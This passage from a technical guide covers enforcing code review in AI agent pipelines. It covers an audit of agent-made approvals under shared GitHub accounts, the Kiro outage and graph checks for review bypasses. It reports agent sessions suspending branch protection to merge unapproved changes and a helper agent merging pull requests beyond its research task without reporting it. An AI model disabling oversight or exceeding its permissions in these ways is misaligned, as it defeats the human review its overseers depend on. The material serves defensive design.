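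The merge tool should read this record where the reviewer stored it, not in a handoff. Each rewrite can lose the stop status, and a copy doesn't change if the reviewer withdraws the verdict. If only the reviewer can write to the original record, reading it there also prevents the planner's "reviewed and approved" from counting as a verdict. Neither GitHub nor GitLab guarantees this restriction by default. On GitHub, anyone who can write to a repository can set the state of any status check, though a project can require that a check come from a particular app. GitLab's approval policies don't verify that a scan report is authentic. Signatures can help, and *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) applies them to the requirements that agents pass to each other. A later section covers signed records.

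The merge tool also has to act on what it reads. Weng and colleagues tested Skyvern, a browser agent, and found that its policy engine refused a harmful click in every run, but the code that carried out the clicks never read the refusal. They wrote patches of 1 to 366 lines for 38 such faults that they could trigger in practice, enforcing the missing rule in code. The patches stopped the original problem in all 38 cases, and in 23 there was no known way to bypass the fix.

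## Agents acting with people's accounts and permissions

GitHub records which account approved a pull request, but a coding agent may be using the account of the person who started it. Even a merge tool that reads the original approval may therefore be unable to determine whether a person or an agent gave it.

Suppose the shop's owner and manager each have a GitHub account, and the shop requires a person's approval for changes to the payment page. To save time, both let their agents use these accounts. The coder proposes a change from the owner's account, another agent approves it from the manager's, and the releaser merges it. GitHub records the owner as the author and the manager as the approver, although neither may have seen the change.

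An agent using the manager's account may also be able to get around the gate in other ways. If she can copy files straight to the shop's servers, so can any agent with her login, and the gate won't stop it because it only blocks merges. If she can edit the merge rules, an agent can turn off the approval requirement, merge its change, and turn the requirement back on.

The gate property requires that reviewer r did not help write version x. GitHub can only test whether the reviewer's account differs from the author's account. These conditions are equivalent only if each account belongs to one party and no party uses more than one. Every agent that uses an account also gets all of its permissions, and a person's account usually combines the permissions for everything that person does. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, each agent would have only the permissions its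 job needs. The coder could propose changes but not approve them, and the reviewer could approve changes but not merge them.

### An audit of 786 merges

*Who Approved This?* (2026) is an audit by Bashi AI, a London startup, of its own approvals for the 786 pull requests (proposed changes) it merged from 21 July to 16 October 2026. Bashi AI builds software that analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. It was preparing for SOC 2, an outside audit of a company's controls, and had to explain how each change reached its product. SOC 2 doesn't require review by a second person, but the company chose to use such reviews as its evidence.

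The engineering team had a technical lead, who wrote the study, and two software engineers. The lead ran many sessions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in parallel. An orchestrator session ran the merges, a project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and other sessions wrote code. All the lead's sessions used the lead's GitHub account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the merge rules. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had its own account.

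The study links 657 of the 786 pull requests to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 came from the lead's account without a marker. Session transcripts were available for 342 of those, and for 330 of them the transcripts contained the command that opened the pull request.

The gate was GitHub's branch protection, a set of rules for chosen branches (parallel copies of the code). Merging into "main" or "production" needed an approval from an account other than the author's and a pass from a required check called "test". New edits cancelled earlier approvals. The company tightened these rules in steps, which divide the study into three periods. In the setup period, until 27 September, administrators could merge without approval. In the transition period, from 28 September to 2 October, the team worked under the rule but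 sometimes suspended it. From 3 October, enforcement stayed on.

#### Matching GitHub's records to transcripts

GitHub's records gave the account, version and time of each approval and merge. To identify the agents' actions, the lead searched the saved transcripts for every form of approval or merge command, including scripts and loops. He matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it within ten minutes, or within four hours if a script was waiting for tests. He checked random samples by hand and found that all 15 approval matches and 14 of 15 merge matches were correct. In the incorrect match, a different agent command had performed the merge.

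Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the available ones went back only to 14 September, which still covered the transition and enforced periods. They came only from the lead's machine. A match shows that an agent issued a command, but not whether the lead had told it to.

#### Recomputing the gate for each merge

The study didn't assume that branch protection had worked. For every merge, it recomputed from GitHub's records whether the required evidence existed in time:

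```
h = the last version of the pull request before the merge

approved = an account other than the author's approved h
           before the merge, and the approval still stood

runs     = runs of the required check on h
           that started before the merge
latest   = the run in "runs" that started last
checked  = latest exists, succeeded,
           and finished before the merge

gate holds = approved and checked
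```

An approval stands if it is that reviewer's latest review and nobody has dismissed it, so the algorithm also catches verdicts that a reviewer withdrew before the merge. It retrieves every attempt at the check because GitHub returns only the latest by default, and a later rerun could hide an earlier failure. The computation took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could easily run it every night. The algorithm is close to the gate property with a test added, except that it compares accounts instead of parties.

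### Valid approvals from an unknown source

The results exclude 63 pull requests from a bot that updates outside software packages.

| Period and destination | Merges | Exact version approved | Exact version passed the check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, all branches | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, all branches | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |
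| Enforced, main only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |

During setup, the missing step was nearly always the approval. In 264 merges, nobody but the author had approved any version, and in another 22, the approval was for an earlier version.

Once enforcement stayed on, all 263 merges into main passed. An engineer's account had approved the change in 192 of them. In the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from the lead's account, and an agent session had submitted it each time. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried markers of an agent working on the engineer's side. Agents were therefore involved in both the change and its approval in those 57 merges, although GitHub's record looks like one person checking another's work.

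For some of the 71 approvals, the lead had made the decision and a session passed it on. For others, he left the decision to a session, with instructions to review the change adversarially. He kept no record of which were which, and nobody can now determine how many lacked a human decision.

Whether these merges bypassed review depends on what the rule required. If the company had authorised the reviewing session to approve changes, its verdict could count, as the shop reviewer's does. If the rule required a person to decide, an unknown number of the 71 merges bypassed review. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production, and the lead expects that an auditor would think he had approved them himself.

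The 192 merges with an engineer's approval may not all have had a close human review either. One engineer reported that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked their findings and personally decided what to post. The engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff is the list of changed lines).

The gate still had some effect despite the shared accounts. The lead's sessions could not approve pull requests they had opened from his account, so 185 of those pull requests needed approval from an engineer's account before they could be merged into main.

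### Rules that agents switched off and on

The lead's account could switch off branch protection, so the setting did not guarantee review. At 12:59 on 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. At 14:03, another session exempted them again. That session and its helper agents then merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule at 16:19. None of the ten pull requests merged that day had an approval.

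Later suspensions were shorter. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the requirement ten seconds later. From 30 September, during a security emergency that the company had logged, scripts lifted the rule for administrators before individual merges and reimposed it immediately afterward.

In the transition period, 18 of 59 merges lacked the required evidence, and 17 of those went into main or production. Thirteen of the 17 were approved after the merge, and four were never approved. The study calls these merges violations made under deliberate exceptions, so the agents were probably carrying out a human decision to suspend the rule. But every change to the protection rules in the transcripts came from an agent session, and the exceptions had become part of the merge script.

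Anyone who opened GitHub's settings page between two such merges would have found the rule in force, because the page shows only the current settings. The company's plan didn't include API access to GitHub's audit log, so the lead had to reconstruct the history from transcripts and a change log that agents had helped write. To detect brief suspensions of a rule, a company needs a record of every settings change, kept where its agents can't edit it.

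### Branches without protection

On 14 October, the agents had a redesign of the product's pages ready as a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. Only the bottom one was due to merge into main. An engineer had approved all eight. The orchestrator then merged the upper seven, each into the one below it, with a single command that took 58 seconds.

Each merge changed the next pull request in the stack. By the time the command reached the lower six of the seven, their approvals were for outdated versions, and the required check hadn't run on the new versions. The checks started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges and all passed. These six are the only merges in the enforced period that failed the recomputed gate.

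No rule stopped the command, because protection covered only the main and production branches. The company had intended agents to combine work freely on other branches and the gate to test the result before it entered main, which it did. GitHub cancelled the old approval on the bottom pull request, the engineer approved the combined version, the check passed, and the merge followed 14 seconds later. If main is where the release happens, nothing bypassed review under the gate property.

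However, the final approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, and no one can tell from the record whether the engineer examined them as closely as the eight smaller pieces. When a company reports results, it has to say which branches its gate covers, because "98% of merges" and "100% of merges into main" describe the same two weeks. If merges between working branches need evidence too, GitHub's rules can cover any branch whose name matches a pattern.

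### Outdated approvals and misread checks

On protected branches, GitHub handled outdated approvals well. In the transition and enforced periods, it cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because the code had changed after approval. All but one of the 84 got a fresh approval before merging. The other, a production release during the emergency, got its approval five hours after merging.

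The exact-version rule creates some extra work, since one pull request in four needed another approval. In 29 of the 106 cases, the only new edit was a routine update that copied the latest main code into the branch. One engineer described approving again after an update that left the proposed change the same as "close to zero effort". The rule can therefore lead to approvals with very little review, but it also catches the 26 cases where somebody had added new edits to approved code.

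The merge script had a different fault. On 1 October, with enforcement off because of the emergency, the script was the only remaining check on test results. After somebody reran a failed job, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the result of the required check. It merged four pull requests, and the change log recorded all four as having passed. Three had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The failures were probably harmless, because the test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day. The script now looks up the required check for the exact version. With branch protection back on, GitHub checks the same condition independently, so a similar mistake in the script would no longer be enough to merge a pull request that hasn't passed.

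Changes were also merged without meeting the conditions of their approval. Just after the study's cutoff, an engineer approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix. A reviewer with an unmet condition should use GitHub's option to request changes instead of approving.

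### Corrections that were only written down

On 19 August, a helper agent merged two pull requests and replaced a third with a new one, although it had been told only to do research and report back. Its report didn't mention these changes, so the team found out about them from a routine query.

The company responded to problems like this by writing standing rules for later sessions to read. Of 45 such rules written between 21 September and 8 October, 3 were enforced by a mechanism, 7 were partly enforced, and 35 were only instructions. The exact split is uncertain because a language model helped sort the rules and no second person checked the results. Even now, branch protection would only stop the helper agent from merging unapproved pull requests. The agent has the lead's permissions, so it could still merge approved ones against its instructions.

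### How far the audit applies

The audit covers one company, one repository and three people, and its enforced period lasted two weeks. The lead directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the study with help from Claude. He also manages the two engineers he surveyed. No auditor has assessed the evidence, and the source transcripts are confidential. The 27% therefore does not show how often agents elsewhere approve changes through people's accounts.

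The underlying gap in the records also exists outside this company, though. GitHub stores the same fields for every customer, and the study cites another project that moved its agent to a separate identity in October 2026 after finding the same problem. The author also had little reason to invent results that make his own approvals look weak before an audit.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

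An agent with broad permissions can cause damage without merging anything. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

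The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's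 statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

The Financial Times also said that another Amazon coding tool was involved in a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in Amazon. In March, Fortune (2026) described internal documents that had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents" before somebody removed the reference. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

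Both accounts describe an engineer with more power over a live system than intended, which matters more for the design of a gate than the dispute over blame. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that this route had no binding review before. As Amazon argues, a person with the same role could have done the same damage, so a gate would have had to stop that person too. Kiro's default authorisation request goes to the engineer using the tool, so it wouldn't have supplied the missing second approval.

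The outage also shows that guarding merges is not enough. If the shop's agents can delete a database or restart a server through the manager's account, each of those actions is also a release step and needs the same complete mediation as the merge.

### Giving agents their own accounts

If Bashi AI's agents had used their own accounts, GitHub would have recorded the 71 approvals under an agent's name. The company could then have counted them without searching transcripts and written a rule to exclude them.

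A separate account doesn't by itself stop agents from submitting reviews. Bashi AI notes that on GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. Writing a session number into each review doesn't help much either, because an agent that shares an account can write any number.

An agent with its own account may still have access to a person's login. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that an agent with command-line access can find credentials in configuration files, logs and the records of running programs, and that hostile text in a web page can trick it into leaking them. If the shop's coder runs on the manager's laptop, where she is logged in to GitHub, giving the coder a separate account does little to stop it from acting as her. The coder has to run somewhere that doesn't contain her credentials.

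Two accounts do not always represent two independent parties, because a manager could direct one agent to write a change and another to approve it. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the approval rule. Two agents with separate instructions can catch each other's mistakes, but they don't protect against a manager who wants to release something harmful.

#### Reserving some approvals for people

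When a rule needs a person's judgement, GitHub can enforce it with a code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for which files. The study recommends listing only people there and requiring a code owner's approval. Agents can still comment and review, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. GitHub's *December ‘25 enterprise roundup* (2025) announced a similar option to require a review from a specific team.

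The code-owners file needs a human owner too, or one agent could change the list with another agent's approval. The rule also fails if any agent can log in as one of the listed people, as was the case at Bashi AI.

Builders also have to control who can dismiss a review that blocks a merge. According to the newsletter Main Branch, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository could once do this, so an agent with that access could have dismissed a person's objection. GitHub now lets a project limit dismissals to specific users, teams or apps.

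Human approval takes time. In less than three weeks, the lead's sessions submitted 88 approvals on the engineers' pull requests, and under a strict rule people would have had to give all of them. If the reviewers can't keep up, they may start approving without reading. The record would then show the required human approvals, even though the review had become worse. The shop could require human approval only for changes to payments, logins and customer data, and authorise its AI reviewer to approve everything else under the reviewer's own account.

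### GitHub's rules for its own agents

GitHub sells agents that write code and agents that review it, both under the name Copilot. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) sets out the current rules for the reviewer, which are still in public preview. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* gives the rules for the agent that writes code.

| Situation | GitHub's default | Available setting |
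|---|---|---|
| Copilot reviews a pull request | It comments and says whether the change seems ready, but this doesn't count as an approval | Administrators can let its approvals count, and can limit them to certain files |
| Somebody edits the code after Copilot approves it | GitHub cancels the approval | Copilot can review each new version automatically |
| A person asks Copilot to write a change and then approves it | The approval doesn't count, and another reviewer has to approve | |
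| Copilot's change would trigger automated workflows | The workflows wait for a person's approval | Administrators can let them run at once |

The rule that bars the person who requested a change from approving it treats the requester as a kind of author, so that one person can't direct the work and then approve it. It would not have helped Bashi AI, where the agents were Claude Code sessions running under people's own accounts, so GitHub had no requester to exclude.

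Once administrators enable approvals from Copilot, its approval satisfies the approval rule just as a teammate's does. Since August 2026, Copilot has also been able to review pull requests from bots, including GitHub's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). A project that combines these features should test whether Copilot's approval alone can release a change that Copilot wrote. If it can, the project has to decide whether to treat the reviewer and the coding agent as separate parties.

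Copilot's reviewer takes a project's review instructions from the branch under review, not from main. GitHub presents this as a convenience because developers can test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets the author of a change alter the reviewer's instructions in the same change. The shop should therefore keep those instruction files off the list of files that Copilot can approve, and require a person to approve any change to them.

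Requiring approval before automated workflows start matters because they can run code from a change before anyone has reviewed it, sometimes with permission to write to the repository. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes this wait for teams that want test results sooner. GitHub warns that with this setting, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access. Requiring review before merging gives little protection if the change can already act on the repository before that review. A project that skips the wait should first remove write permissions and secrets from every workflow the change can trigger.

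### Settings and credentials out of the agents' reach

An agent that can edit the merge rules can suspend them, even if it usually behaves well. Bashi AI recommends that agents keep permission to open pull requests, push edits and merge, but that only people be able to change branch protection. This would have prevented the ten-second suspension, unless the script had been able to use a person's login. The restriction should also cover settings stored as ordinary files, such as the shop's skip rule, its list of required reviewers and the merge tool's code.

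A stricter option is to give agents no permission to merge. Only the merge tool holds the release credential, the key or password that allows changes to main. When the shop's releaser asks to merge version 2, the tool looks up the verdict and either merges the change or rejects the request. An agent that skips the review or reads a misleading web page can't merge on its own because it doesn't have the credential.

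GitHub uses a similar design in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents as part of automated jobs. In designing it, GitHub assumed that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent runs in an isolated container and can read the repository but not write to it. It also can't read the key for its own language model, because a separate program adds the key to each call to the model. When the agent wants to open a pull request or post a comment, it places a request in a buffer. After the agent finishes, ordinary programs discard any kind of action the builder hasn't allowed, limit the number of actions (for example, to at most three pull requests), and remove secrets and unwanted content. A separate job with write permission then carries out the remaining requests.

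Those filters control which actions an agent can request, but they don't establish that anyone has reviewed the code. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the manual for this part of the system, shows several ways in which a builder could still leave a gap:

- If the builder lets an agent submit reviews, it can submit approvals too, unless a setting called `allowed-events` excludes them. GitHub recommends allowing only comments by default.
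- An agent can report the result of a check as "success", "neutral" or "skipped". GitHub accepts all three from a required check, so a builder shouldn't make that check the only evidence of review.
- An experimental option merges pull requests after "policy gates" pass, which is only as strict as the policy behind them.
- A request for somebody's review doesn't prove that the repository's rules require a person to approve.

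Holding the credential in one place also makes the merge tool a more attractive target and a single point of failure. An agent that never sees the credential can still have the tool merge unreviewed code, unless the tool itself looks up the version and the review verdict. The tool also needs a credential with narrow permissions, so that a fault in the tool can't delete the repository or rewrite the rules.

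Finally, the credential must be the only one that works. Old access keys, a hosting company's control panel and the manager's right to copy files to the servers are all ways around the merge tool. SLSA and in-toto, frameworks covered in a later section, help a server reject software that arrived by another route. A simpler precaution is to try releasing a harmless unreviewed version with each agent's actual credentials, by every route the builder can list. Every attempt should fail, including an attempt to change the rules first. The builder should repeat the test whenever an agent gets a new tool or permission, and regularly run the merge-by-merge recomputation to look for routes that nobody listed.

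## Checking the workflow graph before it runs

If the builder describes the pipeline as a graph, a program can search all its routes before the first job starts. The search includes routes that were never tested with a harmless release, since those tests cover only the routes somebody thought to list.

A workflow graph consists of nodes, which are the stages, and edges, which are the permitted transitions between them. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, define it as

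G = (V, E, κ_V, κ_E, T, v₀, V_f)

V is the set of nodes and E the set of edges. κ_V gives each node one of eight types: entry, exit, tool, language model, router (which chooses between branches), human, subgraph (a smaller workflow inside the larger one) or passthrough. κ_E marks each edge as direct, conditional, parallel or loop. T lists the tools that each tool node can call, v₀ is the entry, and V_f is the set of exits. To check for reviews, the builder also has to mark which nodes review work and which release it.

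### Searching for a path around the reviewer

Suppose the shop built its pipeline before it had a reviewer. If one of the coder's tools crashed, a recovery stage restored the last saved files and sent them to the releaser. The owner later put a reviewer between the coder and the releaser but forgot about the recovery stage:

```
start    → planner
planner  → coder
coder    → reviewer    (new version ready)
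coder    → recovery    (a tool crashed)
recovery → releaser    (saved files restored)
reviewer → releaser    (pass)
reviewer → coder       (fail)
releaser → end
```

A program can test whether the review can be bypassed by deleting the reviewer and its edges from the graph, then searching from the start. If the search still reaches the releaser, some path bypasses the review. Here the search goes through the planner, the coder and the recovery stage to the releaser. The program can print that path for the owner. If she redirects the recovery stage to the reviewer and repeats the test, the search ends at the recovery stage without reaching the releaser.

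Deleting the reviewer removes every path through it and no others, so the search finds a path exactly when the given graph contains one that bypasses review. The search visits each node and edge at most once, so it runs in linear time, O(|V| + |E|).

Almost every job in the faulty graph passes through the reviewer, because tools rarely crash. The graph would therefore pass a test run without a crash, and it would also pass a check that only looks for a review node. The gate property requires the reviewer to be on every path to release. In graph theory, such a node "dominates" the release step. *Dense Interprocedural Dominance in Acyclic Graphs* (2026) explains that one node dominates another when no run can reach the second while avoiding the first.

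If the shop requires three reviewers, the program has to search three times, deleting a different reviewer each time. Deleting all three at once can only show that every path includes at least one of them.

#### Late edits and verdicts other than a pass

The basic test misses edits made after the review. Suppose the shop adds a formatter, which tidies the code, between the reviewer and the releaser. Every path from the start still includes the reviewer, but the shop now releases versions that nobody reviewed. The program can detect this by also searching from every node that can change the code.

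*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar fault in OpenAIWorkshop, an open-source project built with Microsoft's Agent Framework. Its workflow returned the final refinement of a result without sending it to the reviewer. The maintainers have since fixed the fault.

The basic test also accepts a graph in which the reviewer's "fail" or "timed out" leads to the releaser. To catch this, the program can keep the reviewer and delete only the edge that follows a pass. This version still finds every path around the reviewer, because a path that avoids the reviewer also avoids its pass edge. With both changes, the test is:

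```
delete the edge that follows the reviewer's "pass"
sources = start + every node that can change the code
reached = every node reachable from the sources
bypass  = any release step in "reached"
```

One search can start from all the sources at once, so the running time is still linear. The graph needs a separate edge for each verdict, because if a single edge leads from the reviewer to a releaser that interprets the reply, there is no pass edge to delete.

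### How Agentproof reads and checks a graph

Agentproof is a program that extracts the graph from a workflow's software, so the builder doesn't have to draw it. It supports four agent frameworks, which describe workflows differently. In LangGraph, developers declare nodes and edges directly. CrewAI takes a list of tasks and a setting for how to run them, AutoGen arranges agents in a group chat, and Google's ADK nests agents inside sequences, loops and parallel groups. Agentproof converts all of these into the same kind of graph and adds entry and exit nodes where a framework has none.

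General-purpose checkers such as SPIN could test the same properties, but somebody would first have to rewrite each workflow in the checker's language. Xavier and colleagues needed about 60 lines to do this for an eight-node email workflow.

Agentproof runs six structural checks:

| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exit reachability | The entry leads to every exit |
| Reverse reachability | Every node that a job can reach leads to some exit |
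| Dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge |
| Router shape | Every edge out of a router is conditional |
| Human gate | The graph contains at least one human node |
| Tool declaration | Every tool node lists its tools |

When a check fails, Agentproof can print a path that leads to the fault. In the email workflow, for example, the path ends at a stage that drafts replies to ordinary emails, because the developer never connected that stage to the one that sends the replies.

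The human-gate check only looks for a human node somewhere in the graph. If the shop's reviewer were a person, the graph with the forgotten edge would pass. An optional version runs the deletion test by removing all the human nodes and searching for a path to any tool the builder has listed as sensitive. A builder who wants review to be unavoidable has to choose this version.

The structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. The workflows in the study had 5 to 12 nodes, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to skip the checks.

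#### Ordering rules

Agentproof can also check rules about the order of events. It compiles each rule into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur. An automaton for the shop's review rule would start in the state "unreviewed" and work like this:

| Current state | After an edit | After a pass | After a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Unreviewed | Reviewed | Violation |
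| Reviewed | Unreviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed |

A program combines the automaton with the graph by searching through pairs of a node and a state. In the pipeline with the formatter, a passing review changes the state to "reviewed", the formatter's edit changes it back to "unreviewed", and the merge is then a violation. The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of states. Agentproof never explored more than 24 pairs in the study.

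*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists growth in the number of states as a common limitation of this kind of checking. Combining ten rules with three states each in a single automaton would produce 59,049 combinations. If the workflow has to satisfy all ten rules, the program can avoid this growth by checking them one at a time.

None of the seven forms in Agentproof's rule language directly expresses the shop's rule. One of the study's examples, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires an approval to follow a deployment, which is the wrong order for a gate. The automaton that Xavier and colleagues define for this form registers a violation only if a second deployment happens before any approval, so a single deployment that nobody ever approves doesn't break the rule. Because the language has no operators for past events, a builder can't just write "approved before deployment".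 The deletion test or a custom automaton would work better.

#### Keeping the checker out of reach

Agentproof is also meant to catch malicious changes to a workflow, such as an added branch that bypasses an approval. Xavier and colleagues assume that an attacker can edit the workflow but not the checker or the build system that runs it. They haven't tested whether a skilled attacker could design a harmful graph that passes all six checks.

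The shop should run the test on every change to the graph and reject any change that fails. The list of reviewer nodes needs the same protection as the checker, because a coder that could label its own node "reviewer" would pass the test.

### Faults found in test workflows and real projects

Xavier and colleagues ran the six checks on 18 workflows. Five had a structural defect, and ten broke the human-gate rule. Two workflows had dead ends. In another, a brainstorming group, the agents took turns forever because no path led to the exit.

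These percentages don't show how common such faults are in practice, because the researchers wrote all 18 workflows and included known bad patterns to see whether the tool would find them. The 55% counts workflows with no human node at all, including some for low-risk jobs that may not need one, so it isn't a rate of bypassed reviews. Excluding debatable cases, the paper gives the human-gate check a precision of 75%, with one false alarm. This implies that three of the ten flagged workflows were clear violations and six were debatable.

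The study illustrates the advantage of searching every path. The researchers generated ten random runs of each workflow and checked them against 15 ordering rules. For two kinds of rule, searching the graphs found every violation that the runs had revealed. It also found a missing human review of an email draft, on a path that the random runs hadn't taken.

Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how a developer had connected or configured the steps. About a quarter of these bugs were visible from the nodes and edges alone. The others depended on how the steps behave, for example when two parallel steps overwrite the same data.

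Their checker, APSIS, therefore adds information about behaviour to the graph. They tested it on 135 faulty workflows and the corrected version of each:

| Checker | Faulty workflows flagged | Corrected workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| APSIS, using nodes and edges only | 50% | not given |
| APSIS in full | 84% | 8% |
| Three language models as judges | 77% to 88% | 49% to 67% |

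The first row matters most for a builder because it means a framework can accept a workflow with faulty logic and give no warning. The language models found about as many faults as APSIS but also flagged about half or more of the corrected workflows.

APSIS then found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 open-source repositories, and maintainers have fixed 33 of them. These figures aren't prevalence rates either, and most of the bugs are unrelated to review.

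### Soundness in business-process research

Researchers who study business processes, such as handling an insurance claim, have checked workflow graphs since the 1990s. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the central idea, soundness, to Wil van der Aalst's papers from 1997 and 1998. He modelled a process as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as people complete tasks. Chen and colleagues summarise a sound process as one in which every case can complete, every case completes properly, and no task is dead (unable ever to run).

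A sound workflow can still let jobs bypass review. The shop's graph with the forgotten edge is sound because every job can finish and every stage can run. If the only edge into the releaser were missing, no job could bypass review, but none could ship either. Agentproof's first three checks resemble a soundness check, so a builder also needs the deletion test.

Soundness can also be much harder to check. According to *Bounded Loops*, it becomes undecidable for nets with reset arcs, which empty a place however many tokens it holds, so no program can give the right answer for every such net. An agent pipeline can need reset arcs if, for example, a repair step restores a budget the agents have spent. The deletion test stays simple because it ignores budgets and counts.

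Chen and colleagues also point out that the designer of a business process usually fixes the possible next steps in advance, whereas in an agent workflow a model can return the name of the next step while the job is running.

### Routes that a model chooses

In LangGraph, a function can choose the next node, and that function can call a language model. According to LangChain's *add_conditional_edges*, the drawn graph shows every node as a possible destination unless the developer lists the possible ones. Without that list, the deletion test finds a path to the releaser. This result is correct, because nothing in the graph prevents the function from returning the releaser's name.

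The remedy is to list the destinations, but some ways of listing them may not block unlisted routes. One option is a path map, a table that converts the function's return values into node names. In a bug that Chen and colleagues found in LangChain's own code, the function returned a value that wasn't in the map and the run crashed, which is the safe way for a gate to fail. Another option is to annotate the function with its permitted destinations. For `Command` routing, LangChain's *Graph API* describes this annotation as specifying which edges to draw, so a builder shouldn't assume that it also blocks other routes. If it doesn't, the test could pass on a graph that omits a real route. The permitted-graph defence described earlier avoids this problem because it checks each call against the graph during the job.

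*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes every transition that a program permits, because nobody can predict which one a model will choose. Agentproof's search does the same. This can cause false alarms, for example when two conditions on a path can never both hold. But a pass holds for every choice the model could make within the graph.

LangChain warns against giving a node both a fixed edge and a function that chooses the next node, because both routes can run. The deletion test finds any old fixed edge from the coder to the releaser, which could let the release start alongside the review.

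The test's result is harder to interpret when the coder's work goes to both the reviewer and a stage that writes release notes, and both lead to the releaser. The test reports the path through the release notes stage, which is a false alarm if the releaser waits for both branches. In LangGraph, however, a node becomes active when it receives input on any incoming edge, so the releaser could run before a slow review finishes. Chen and colleagues found real workflows in which a step that should have waited for several branches ran more than once.

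### Graphs that change while a job is paused

Some frameworks let agents or developers change the graph during a job, and an earlier test result doesn't apply to the new graph. Xavier and colleagues recommend checking the graph again after each change or prohibiting changes.

Even that can miss a bypass if a job is paused when the change happens. LangGraph lets developers add nodes and change edges while a job waits, and the job resumes on the new graph. Suppose the shop's pipeline has a stage that waits for the manager to choose a release time, and the owner moves the reviewer:

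```
old: coder → wait → reviewer → releaser
new: coder → reviewer → wait → releaser
```

Both graphs pass the test. But a job that paused under the old graph hasn't been reviewed yet, and under the new graph it goes straight from the waiting stage to the releaser. To find such jobs, the program can also search from every stage where an unreviewed job is paused. The shop should send those jobs back to the reviewer.

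### Missing nodes and edges

The test is reliable only if the extracted graph is accurate. Agentproof found every node and edge in 27 test cases, but these were small stand-ins for real workflows. It recognises human nodes in LangGraph by looking for "human" in the name, so a node called "manager_approval" would be classified as a language model and cause a false alarm. The opposite mistake would be worse. If a model ran a stage called "human_tone_check", the program would delete it as a human node, which could hide a path around the real approval.

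Real projects are harder to read. Wang and colleagues ran three extraction tools on the same 60 projects:

| Tool | Projects analysed | Median nodes found | Median edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 59 | 17 | 28 |
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 2.5 | 2 |

Finding more edges doesn't prove that they are the right ones, but the three tools' results differ too much for all of them to be recovering the full graph. A missing edge may be the one that bypasses review. If a tool finds no edges at all, the search can't reach the releaser, so the test passes whether or not the workflow can bypass review.

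The builder can check the test by running the search once with nothing deleted and confirming that it reaches the releaser. They can also add a known bypass to a copy of the workflow and see whether the test reports it.

### Actions that the graph doesn't show

A coder with a merge tool can release code without following an edge to the releaser. The builder should therefore mark every node that can release anything as a release step, whether through a tool or a login on its machine. A coder with the manager's login would then fail the test immediately. AgentFlow makes some of this easier by drawing an edge from each agent to each of its tools. If a tool requires approval, the approval appears as a node between the agent and the tool, and the program can delete that node like any other reviewer.

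People or programs may also be able to start a stage without going through the graph. AutoGPT, a platform for building and running agents, had this problem before version 0.6.59. According to *CVE-2026-45023 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), AutoGPT checked a user's credit when it ran a graph, but skipped the check when it received a direct request to run a single block, its term for a step. The entry lists the fault under CWE-841, MITRE's category for failures to enforce required steps.

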